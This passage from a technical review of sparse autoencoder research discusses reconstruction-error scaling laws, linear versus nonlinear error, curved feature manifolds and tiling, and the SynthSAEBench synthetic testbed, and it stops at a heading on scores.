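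A wider dictionary normally has a smaller error, so the obvious remedy is to keep widening it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a study that OpenAI first released in 2024, measured how far this goes. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small and on a family of models that included GPT-4. They scaled every activation to the same length first, which limits the effect of the very large ones. On GPT-4, the error fell with training compute along the curve

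$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where L is the FVU and C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. The second term shrinks slowly, and halving it takes about 3,800 times as much compute. The first term doesn't shrink at all. If the curve held at every scale, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still have an FVU of about 0.15, and no budget could bring it below 0.09.

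A separate fit covers SAEs trained until they stopped improving, with n latents in total and k active on each input:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The last term does not contain n, so it sets a floor on the error for each k: 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.16 with 512. Widening the dictionary reduces the rest of the error faster when more latents are active. Halving it takes about 71 times as many latents at k = 32, but 12 times as many at k = 512.

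The two formulas give different floors for the same model, and no k in the tested range brings the second floor down to 0.09. Gao and colleagues also call the compute curve "arguably unprincipled", because it compares SAEs of different sizes by their reconstructions, when researchers want the latents. So I would not treat either floor as a measurement of how much is unexplainable.

The floor can't be permanent, because a TopK SAE with enough latents could give every activation its own latent, as in Dorrell's argument, and reconstruct it perfectly. Gao and colleagues therefore did not expect a constant term, and added one only because the curves fitted much worse without it. They suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that reconstruction of the least structured ones improves very slowly.

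They tested this idea on pure random noise with 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 Small's activations. With n latents, the error on noise fell as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 Small. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents on GPT-2 Small and more than 30 million times as many on noise. The error from a noisy component would therefore look constant over any range of dictionary sizes anyone could train. Noise could produce the floor, but so could other things, including features that follow a curve.

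Whether the error levels off or keeps declining very slowly hardly matters for anyone planning to train a larger SAE, because in both cases widening the dictionary at a fixed number of active latents eventually stops being a practical way to reduce it.

### GPT-4 running on a reconstruction

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of the latents were dead. When they replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

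A model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do a great deal, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its ability. But it looks much worse than the usual score, which is the fraction of the damage from setting the activation to zero that the SAE avoids. The same SAE scored 98.2% on that measure. Setting the residual stream to zero ruins the predictions so thoroughly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

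The loss would probably be worse on long documents, because the texts in the experiment were only 64 tokens long and later tokens are harder to reconstruct. More training would probably have reduced the loss, since the researchers ran out of compute before the 16-million-latent SAE had finished improving. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same error at a given k, which suggests that the error grows with the model unless the dictionary grows too.

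### Linear and nonlinear error

The scaling law describes how large the error is but reveals little about what it contains. To investigate its contents, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error from the activation in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

Suppose an activation is 3u + 2v, where u and v are perpendicular feature directions of length one, and the dictionary has a latent for u only. The error is then 2v. Projecting the activation onto v gives exactly this error, however strong v is. Projection is linear, so a linear map can predict the error from a missing feature, provided no other feature shares its direction. A linear map cannot fully predict mistakes that the SAE introduces, such as a latent firing when it shouldn't, because those depend on thresholds and on which other latents are active.

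Engels and colleagues fitted the linear map B that best predicts the error vector from the activation. This splits the error into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

They did this for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using open SAEs trained by other groups. The data came from 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations, 150,000 for fitting and the rest for testing.

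Their first result concerned only the size of the error. A linear probe, which computes one number from each activation, accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length (the R²). They report this range for every SAE they tried, although their layer-by-layer plots dip lower in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length, the number of active latents or the token's identity, did much worse, except in the first few layers, where the token was the better predictor.

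A linear probe can predict the squared length of a sum of sparse features. Suppose u and v are orthogonal unit directions, and that u always has strength 3 when present and v always has strength 2. A probe along 3u + 2v then gives the exact squared length, which is 9 for u alone, 4 for v alone and 13 for both. The prediction becomes less accurate when strengths vary or directions overlap. A highly predictable error length therefore suggests that much of the error consists of features the SAE has not learned.

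Predicting the whole error vector is harder. The R² ranged from 15% to 72%, and was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. Shrinkage alone does not explain why the error is predictable. The reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were about 10% too short, and an error that was just a tenth of the activation would be a perfectly linear function of it. But the predicted error would then point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the measured value was about 0.5.

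### The same tokens at every size

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths token by token, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They predicted the larger SAE's error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's error by a constant. This worked well for every pair of sizes, though less well when the sizes were far apart. Small and large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly.

The linear part of the error shrank as the SAEs got wider, as expected if a wider dictionary picks up more of the missing features. With about 60 active latents, the nonlinear part stayed roughly the same size as width increased, both on average and on individual tokens.

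Suppose a small SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and half of its error is linear, which leaves 0.15 as nonlinear error. Suppose a larger SAE has an FVU of 0.20, but only a quarter of its error is linear. Its nonlinear error is also 0.15, so the larger SAE reduced only the linear error, from 0.15 to 0.05.

This pattern held at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, both near the middle of their models. At four other layers, two in each model, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width. Few SAEs with comparable sparsity exist for those layers, so the evidence is limited, but it is a reason not to call the constant part a general property of language models. Raising the number of active latents reduced the nonlinear error in the middle layers as well.

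The further claim that the nonlinear error would stay constant in SAEs larger than anyone has trained is an extrapolation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* fits the total FVU for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the curve 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. The curve gives 0.31 at 16,384 latents and 0.22 at about a million, and it would take roughly 47 million to come within 0.01 of the 0.186 floor.

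| Quantity | Measured | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | falls as the dictionary widens | levels off at an FVU of 0.186 |
| Nonlinear error | roughly constant at two middle layers; falls somewhat at four others | stays constant at any width |
| Linear error | shrinks as the dictionary widens | never quite disappears, because the floor for the total lies above the nonlinear error |

The floor of 0.186 is close to the 0.19 that the OpenAI formula gives for GPT-4 with 64 active latents. The models, the training text and the scaling of the activations all differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

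### How different are the two parts?

If the linear error consists of missing features and the nonlinear error of something else, a new SAE should reconstruct the linear part better. Engels and colleagues tested this with an SAE of 16,000 latents whose error split about evenly between the two. They trained one new SAE on each part until it stopped improving, after about 100 million tokens. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.54 on the linear error and 0.59 on the nonlinear error.

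The difference is in the expected direction but small. The SAE explained 41% of the nonlinear error, so it found a lot of structure in the part expected to be less learnable. When a language model used written descriptions to predict when the SAE's latents would fire, it also did only about five percentage points worse.

Neither score is firm evidence that the latents correspond to features of the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights often score about as well on reconstruction and interpretability as SAEs trained on trained transformers. An SAE can therefore do well on these measures without finding anything the transformer learned. Comparing the two parts of the error is more useful than either score alone, but a five-point gap doesn't clearly distinguish them.

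Engels and colleagues added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the model on each result. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps helped slightly more than its share. The test gave no sign that the nonlinear error is harmless noise.

If the nonlinear error came from the SAE choosing the wrong latents, better encoding might remove it. An SAE's encoder chooses latents in a single step, whereas gradient pursuit searches for a good combination separately for each activation. With the same dictionary and number of active latents, gradient pursuit lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error.

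This result fits poorly with Engels and colleagues' proposal that the nonlinear error comes mainly from the SAE's own mistakes. They suggest that the search fixed only easy errors, such as latents that fire too weakly. Alternatively, most of the nonlinear error may come from the limit on active latents or from the dictionary itself, in which case no encoder could remove much of it.

Better results came from SAEs trained on the components that add up to the residual stream, namely the previous layer's residual stream and the outputs of the attention block and MLP. These SAEs predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and between 6% and 10% of the total error. That could help someone tracing a computation from layer to layer, but most of the error remains unexplained.

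### Reproducing the pattern with known ingredients

Since nobody knows what a real error contains, Engels and colleagues built artificial ones. They treated the output of a 16,000-latent SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B as if it were an activation, which gave them realistic data whose features they knew exactly. They could hide some latents to imitate missing features, add noise to the data to imitate dense, unstructured content, and add noise to the reconstruction to imitate the SAE's own mistakes.

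The split worked well on these data. The estimate of the SAE's mistakes, taken from the nonlinear error, had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction. The estimate of dense content had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the data. Each estimate correlated only weakly with the other kind of noise (0.10 and 0.14).

A simpler testbed did not reproduce the pattern. It had 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once, and the only error came from leaving out some of the directions. The nonlinear error should have stayed constant as the share of missing directions grew, but it rose to a peak in the middle of the range and then fell. Engels and colleagues attribute this to the lack of realistic structure among the directions.

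A short calculation suggests a more specific reason. Suppose the missing features hold a share p of the variance, and both missing and learned features are spread evenly over all the dimensions. No linear map can then separate them, and the best linear prediction of the error is p times the activation. This leaves p(1 − p) of the variance as "nonlinear" error, which rises and falls in this way and peaks at p = 0.5. So in heavy superposition, missing features alone can produce nonlinear error, even though the label suggests a different cause.

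The 16,000-latent SAE on Gemma had an FVU of 0.31, so about 31% of its error would be linearly predictable if the missing material were spread evenly across directions. About half was predictable, so the missing material must lie partly in directions of its own. We still don't know how much of the remaining nonlinear error consists of overlapping missing features. The semi-artificial data can't settle this, because its features come from a dictionary that an SAE has already managed to learn.

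### The dispute over harmful errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 Small's residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction and, separately, with a random point equally far from the original activation. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. If the error were mostly unstructured noise, the two should have had about the same effect. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that the SAEs were systematically missing something important.

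Engels and colleagues report on two follow-up studies, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and the other by Lee and Heimersheim, that used a different baseline. Both moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction, and the effect disappeared.

In 768 dimensions, a random step puts on average only 1/768 of its squared length along any one direction, so it barely changes most of the features that later layers read. The difference between two real activations consists of things the model represents. The same is true of an SAE's error if it contains features missing from the dictionary, and the error would then be expected to do more damage than random noise.

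I find the replies convincing about the word "pathological", but they give little reason to ignore the error. If the error does as much damage as swapping in real content of the same size, it probably consists of content that the model uses.

The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a direction that had the most variance but no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token of a text. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents on that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

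Conversely, a component with little of the variance can have a large effect on the model's answers. In a 2026 report reviewed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Gurnee and colleagues isolated the component of a concept's vector most closely tied to what the model might output. That component typically held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When they replaced it with the same component of a second concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the rest of the vector instead.

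These figures come from a single task, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment. They also don't show whether SAEs preserve the small component. But they make it hard to assume that an SAE with an FVU of 0.2 has captured 80% of what matters.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Engels, Smith and Tegmark use "dark matter" for the unexplained variance, while Chris Olah had used it for features too rare for any dictionary to find. In his notes for Anthropic, Olah explained that he meant the phrase in its older astronomical sense, matter that nobody can observe directly but whose influence is visible. Reconstruction error is easier to observe, since subtracting the reconstruction from the activation gives it exactly.

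The size of the reconstruction error doesn't tell us how many features the dictionary is missing. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to the average error, so a dictionary could miss it and still have an FVU close to zero. An SAE could also have a latent for every feature and still have a large error, because it allows too few latents to be active at once.

Olah's dark matter consists of rare features that the dictionary misses. How much of the reconstruction error it explains depends on how many of these features there are and how often they fire. Suppose a model has a billion equally strong features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and a dictionary has latents for the 12 million most common. The missing features would account for about a fifth of all firings, and for roughly a fifth of the variance if the features were independent and nearly perpendicular.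 If frequency fell with the square of the rank instead, the missing features would account for less than one firing in ten million. Dark matter could therefore make up a large part of the reconstruction error or almost none of it, and nobody has measured the frequencies well enough to tell.

Other papers also use "dark matter" for the error terms in circuit graphs, which measure influence on the output rather than variance. The percentages of dark matter reported in different papers are therefore often not comparable.

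### Reducing the error since 2024

If a large part of the error consists of missing features, an SAE that needs to cover fewer subjects should have less error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations on clinical text alone had a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and that linear maps predicted less of it. The specialised SAEs had apparently learned many of the features that the general ones lacked.

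A larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear, so specialisation seems to help mostly with the error that a wider dictionary would also reduce. The two sets of SAEs came from different groups with different training procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject matter.

Delisle and Tan reduced the error by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error in the remaining directions by 33.9%, lowering the unexplained share there from 33% to about 22%. In the other models they tested, the improvement was 0.8% to 4.9%. Where one direction dominated, running the model on the new reconstructions also damaged its text prediction less, by up to 44%.

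Nothing makes an ordinary TopK SAE represent the dominant direction with a single latent, and each of the ten dictionaries spread it over 38 to 106 latents that pointed only partly along it. The other components of those latents had to cancel out, so switching off any one of them did a lot of damage, which made them look like some of the most important latents in the dictionary. But SAEs that differed only in their random starting point learned different sets of these latents, and in the worst-affected models about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run.

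In GPT-2, a small L1 penalty raised the share of the top 50 latents that matched between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction by less than 1%. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly the same error but differ in which latents matter most.

These SAEs had only four latents per dimension and were trained on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so their error rates are probably higher than those of larger SAEs trained on more text. But removing the dominant direction made little difference in most of the models, so most of their error needs another explanation.

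## Do curved or multi-dimensional features explain the limits?

So far, a feature has meant a single direction that an activation contains to a greater or lesser degree. Concepts such as colour, temperature and year don't fit that picture easily, because they can take many values, which a model may arrange along a curve or a surface. Researchers call such a feature a feature manifold. An SAE has to rebuild it from straight directions, so a few common manifolds could use up much of the SAE's dictionary and still leave an error.

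### The days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. They then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, one group's rebuilt activations lay on a circle, with the days of the week in order around it. Other groups gave circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

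A circle can't be split into two ordinary features, one for each axis, even though it lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts, and breeds of dog are an example of parts that are never active together. A circle is not reducible in either way, because its coordinates depend on each other (a point whose horizontal coordinate is 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0) and most points have nonzero values for both.

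The positions between the days also seem meaningful. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gradually moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from the average for one day to the average for the next, and the model's predictions changed smoothly.

How models use the circles is less settled. Engels and colleagues concluded from experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that the circles were the unit of computation for questions about adding days or months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found a different method in Llama 3.1 8B. To name the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114.

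The circle of months is present where the model reads "August". But at the position where the model answers, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition at layer 18. The model therefore represents months with a circle but doesn't add by moving around it. Multi-dimensional features still take part in the computation, because the model represents numbers with circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10.

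### Why a circle uses up latents

Four latents can rebuild a circle exactly if they point up, down, left and right. They come in opposite pairs because a latent's strength can't be negative. But most points on the circle then need two active latents, which SAE training discourages. The alternative is tiling, in which many latents point at different parts of the circle and each fires only on a short arc.

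The table gives calculated values for evenly spaced latents on a circle of radius 1, assuming an ideal encoder. The middle column applies when only one latent may be active, and the last column applies when there is an L1 penalty of weight λ.

| Latents | Average squared error with one active latent | Average penalty for an exact copy from the two nearest latents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273λ |
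| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055λ |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.013λ |
| 32 | 0.003 | 1.003λ |

Under both kinds of sparsity, each added latent improves the approximation a little, but none makes it exact. Weekdays are a mild case because seven latents would cover them exactly. Colours and temperatures vary continuously, so no finite number of latents would do the same.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, produced tiling in a testbed with only two dimensions. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, and the loss kept improving until dozens of latents represented the circle.

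With one active latent, doubling the number of latents, n, cuts the error on a circle to about a quarter, so the error falls as n⁻². The error falls more slowly on manifolds with more dimensions. Halving the width of the tiles on a d-dimensional manifold takes 2ᵈ times as many latents, so the error falls roughly as n^(−2/d). Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed a similar rule for whole neural networks, in which the loss should fall roughly as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters.

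### Sharing latents between features

Tiling affects the rest of the dictionary because a latent used to tile a common manifold is not available for a rare feature. Michaud and colleagues adapted a model from Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) to work out how an SAE should divide its latents. Brill's model treats a network as dividing its capacity among many separate parts of the data.

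They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The loss is then a sum over features. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ of the N latents, the average loss is the sum of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where Lᵢ is the loss on that feature. (Absorption, hedging and superposition itself all violate these assumptions.)

If every feature were a single direction of fixed strength, one latent would complete it, and N latents would go to the N most common features. For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency falls with rank as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. One more latent on feature i then lowers the total loss by about βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β). In the best division this gain is the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a latent would help. Solving for nᵢ gives

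$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

Let D be the number of features that receive at least one latent. The rarest of them has exactly one, so nᵢ = (D/i)^γ, and adding up all the latents gives

$$N = D^{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

When α is below β, γ is less than 1 and the sum grows as D^(1−γ). D is then proportional to N, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds about ten times as many features. When α is above β, the sum approaches a constant and D grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). Most of the new latents then go to manifolds that the SAE has already found.

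With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the exponent is 1.25/1.5, or 0.83. Ignoring constants, a million latents yield about 100,000 features. Solving the equation above with its constants gives a much lower number. The table compares that number with the result for a case where α is less than β.

| α | β | Features found with 1 million latents | Features found with 10 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 26,000 | 174,000 |
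| 0.25 | 0.5 | 190,000 | 1.8 million |

In the first case, half of the million latents represent the ten most common features. Even in the second, benign case, four in five latents add detail to features that already have a latent.

A single manifold can cause the problem. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common feature was a manifold, and each of the others needed one latent. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

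### Which regime are real SAEs in?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open, because nobody knows the true frequencies of a language model's features or the shapes of its manifolds. They do offer rough estimates of α and β.

To estimate α, they ranked the latents of several Gemma Scope SAEs by firing frequency. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But frequency in the model is i^−(1+α), so 1 + α would be 0.74 or 0.57, and α would be −0.26 or −0.43. Both values are below any positive β, which would put the SAEs in the benign regime. Zipf's law, which roughly fits the concepts in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, also gives a low α, of zero.

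This correction is inconclusive because latents may not correspond one-to-one with features. If a hundred latents tile one common manifold, each fires on only a fraction of the manifold's occurrences, so the ranking of latents looks flatter than the ranking of features. Heavy tiling could therefore produce the same gentle slopes. A second estimate uses the rates at which language models improve with size, and assumes that SAE features are also the units that models learn one by one. Michaud and colleagues call this estimate, which puts α between 0.07 and 0.34, highly speculative.

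To estimate β, they trained ReLU SAEs on points from the surfaces of spheres. For spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. At that rate, a hundred times as many latents lower the loss by only about a fifth, but the loss keeps falling across the whole range. This β is below every positive estimate of α, so common manifolds of this shape could take up most of a dictionary's latents.

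But the power law can't continue forever, because these SAEs had an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. Rebuilding a point of length 1 as a vector of length r gives a loss of at least (1 − r)² + 0.1r, which is never below 0.0975. The loss must level off above that value, and the manifold then stops competing for latents, though perhaps only at SAE sizes nobody has trained.

A second experiment in the same paper provides what Michaud and colleagues consider probably the strongest argument against the worrying regime. Features usually vary in strength, so they also sampled points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre. The SAEs then stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, instead of tiling. This is the same efficient solution that needed four latents for the circle.

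A likely reason is that the encoder uses fixed thresholds. A ReLU latent fires when the activation's component along its encoder direction exceeds its threshold. Suppose a latent fires within 30 degrees of its direction when the activation is at distance 1 from the origin. At distance 2 it fires within 64 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it never fires. No single threshold makes a latent fire over a narrow range of directions at every distance.

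This obstacle should matter less for a TopK SAE. It ranks the latents against one another, and doubling the activation doesn't change their order when the biases are small. The experiments covered ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs (in JumpReLU, a latent fires only above a learned threshold), so we can't tell from them whether TopK SAEs would also avoid tiling.

### Tiling in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues looked for tiling in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE, including L1, TopK and Matryoshka versions, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, they chose the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the chosen set reconstructed it. The reconstruction kept improving even after the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. If the SAEs had learned the efficient solution,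 a few latents would have been enough.

Individual latents covered limited regions. Some responded to particular days of the week. Among the latents for years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. Real SAEs, including ReLU-type ones, therefore tile manifolds to some extent, despite the result with varying strengths. The researchers call this "dilution" because many partly redundant latents share each manifold and no small group accounts for it.

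They reproduced the effect using TopK SAEs with 512 latents and a testbed of 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, embedded in 128 dimensions. Small groups of latents represented whole manifolds best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, the manifolds broke into pieces, and with many more, redundant latents fired on each point.

Tiling is a third explanation of feature splitting, besides small dictionaries merging similar features and large dictionaries combining simple ones. On this account, a coarse latent covers a wide region of a manifold, and a larger dictionary divides that region among finer latents. Neither dictionary size is the right one, because the underlying feature is continuous. If a manifold causes the splitting, the fine latents should have a natural order, and neighbouring ones should respond to overlapping ranges of values.

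The latents for years partly fit the manifold explanation. Latents for decades cover successive stretches of the manifold, but a latent for years ending in 7 is active at points spread along its whole length. Together, a decade latent and a final-digit latent look more like two simple features that combine, so one concept can show signs of both explanations.

Looking for near-duplicate directions is an unreliable way to detect tiling. Michaud and colleagues expected heavily tiled manifolds to produce latents with very similar decoder directions, but found few in Gemma Scope. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In one SAE they examined closely, all those neighbours were dead.

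But latents that tile a manifold need not be that close together. If 10,000 latents pointed at random places on a seven-dimensional sphere, a typical latent's nearest neighbour would have a similarity of only about 0.94. Bhalla and colleagues also found that decoder similarity failed to group the latents for days, colours and temperatures, while measures of which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, separated the three much better. The scarcity of near-duplicates is therefore weak evidence against tiling, particularly on the high-dimensional manifolds that could absorb the most latents.

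### The Geometric Wall

Curvature could also explain why a wider dictionary leaves so much error. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, May 2026) compared the shape of each layer's activations with the performance of that layer's SAEs. The study used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

They measured several properties of each layer's activations, including intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which one can move between nearby activations, and curvature. To estimate curvature, they fitted a flat surface to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest. The more the fit worsened in the larger neighbourhood, the higher the estimated curvature.

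At 50 active latents, curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation between layers in how fast error fell as width increased in the 2B model, and 93% in the 9B model. These results are correlations, and neighbouring layers are alike. A flexible curve based only on a layer's depth accounted for even more of the variation, 99% in both models.

To separate shape from depth, Zaher and colleagues tested predictions on blocks of layers left out of the fit. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together gave R² values of 0.83 and 0.96 in the two models. The best predictions from depth alone gave −0.29 and 0.18, where a negative value means that guessing the average would have done better. This is good evidence that shape carries information beyond a layer's position. But neither shape nor depth helped predict what the other left unexplained.

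The correlation also doesn't show that individual features are curved. The measurements describe the activations as a whole, and sparse sums of straight features could look curved by the same test. An activation's 30 nearest neighbours probably share most of its active features, while the 200 nearest include activations with other features, which lie off the flat surface.

The controlled part of the study used 150 synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions. Zaher and colleagues started with flat surfaces of 4 to 16 dimensions and bent all but 13 of them by adding waves of a chosen height. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule for every width. Because they chose dimension and curvature independently, they could separate the two effects. The table shows how much of the variation each accounted for among the 113 curved manifolds with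 at least seven dimensions.

| | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error left at 4,096 latents | 23% | 51% | 76% |

Dimension mainly determined how quickly reconstruction improved, as the tiling argument predicts, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. The experiment excluded manifolds with six or fewer dimensions because 32 active latents can span both such a surface and the directions in which it bends.

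In this testbed, bending a manifold causes error. But each dataset contained only one manifold, present in every sample. A flat 16-dimensional surface needs only 32 latents, with at most 16 active at once, so the SAE was almost guaranteed to succeed on it. The experiment doesn't test thousands of straight features in superposition, which would show whether an SAE can succeed when nothing is curved.

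The evidence from Gemma is weaker. Only six layers, three in each model, had SAEs of enough widths to estimate a constant error term like the one Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4. Within each model, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had a higher constant, as predicted, but three layers would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that curvature leaves an error that even an unlimited number of latents could not remove. The circle is a counterexample, since its error approaches zero as the number of latents grows, even with only one active at a time. In the main text, they make the more defensible claim that adding latents reduces the error only slowly at sizes people can train.

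### Curved features or faulty training?

Removing curvature would not make SAEs reliable, because they also fail when every feature is a straight direction. Absorption and hedging both appear in toy models of this kind, and SAEs miss many features in much larger synthetic datasets without manifolds.

Dead latents are particularly hard to explain with manifolds. In the allocation model, an unused latent can always refine a tile on a common manifold, so an optimal SAE should have no dead latents. Yet most latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet appeared to be dead, which a shortage of latents caused by tiling can't explain.

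Unfinished training could also explain some of the flattening at large widths in the Geometric Wall results. Zaher and colleagues estimate that the Gemma Scope SAEs with a million latents received only about a quarter of the training data they needed to converge. But this would not explain why the effect varies between layers according to their shape, or the errors on curved synthetic manifolds, where every width had the same stopping rule.

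The two accounts overlap in the case of tiling. An SAE could reconstruct a circle exactly with four latents instead of dozens. It uses more because its training objective penalizes each active latent separately, with no reduction for using the same small group across the whole circle. An objective that treated the group as one unit could remove this penalty without any change to the language model.

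Counting the latents on a known manifold, such as years, in dictionaries of several sizes would help to measure how much dictionary capacity tiling uses. In the allocation model, with the values of α and β in the earlier table, a dictionary ten times as wide puts about 9.6 times as many latents on each manifold in the worrying regime and 6.6 times as many in the benign one. If the count stopped growing in wider dictionaries while more latents died, training would be the more likely cause of the missing features.

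## Can larger synthetic testbeds reproduce what happens in language models?

Most testbeds isolate one difficulty. Four features are enough to produce absorption, two to produce hedging, and a single circle to produce tiling. A language model probably has all these difficulties at once, so a method that handles each one alone may still fail when they occur together. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, appears to be the fullest attempt so far to combine several of them in one testbed where all the true features are known. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension. The features are correlated, many belong to hierarchies, and some are far more common than others.

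### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

No neural network is involved. A program generates each activation in five steps:

1. Draw one random number per feature from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The numbers share 25 common factors, so some features tend to fire together and others tend to fire apart.
2. Switch on every feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The most common feature should fire on 40% of samples, which gives a threshold of 0.25. The rarest should fire on 0.05%, which gives 3.29.
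3. Switch off any child feature whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are still on, keep one at random.
4. Give each active feature a strength, which averages 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest. A child's strength also depends on its parent's. If a parent that averages 5 fires at 6, the program multiplies the child's strength by 1.2.
5. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, add up the results, and add a fixed offset.

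On average, 34 features are active per sample. The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with one feature at the top, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 stand alone. Because the third step removes some of the children's firings, the program raises their rates beforehand. For example, if a child is meant to fire on 1% of samples and its parent fires on 10%, the program draws the child at 10%.

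The answer key therefore has separate entries for a general feature and its special cases.

Some of the settings imitate real models. The average length of the activations matches layer 10 of Pythia-160M. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest neighbour, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Other settings are guesses, because nobody knows the right values for a language model. For instance, outside the hierarchy, the correlations between the random numbers in the first step are weak, typically about 0.05, positive or negative.

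### Scores for recovery and reconstruction

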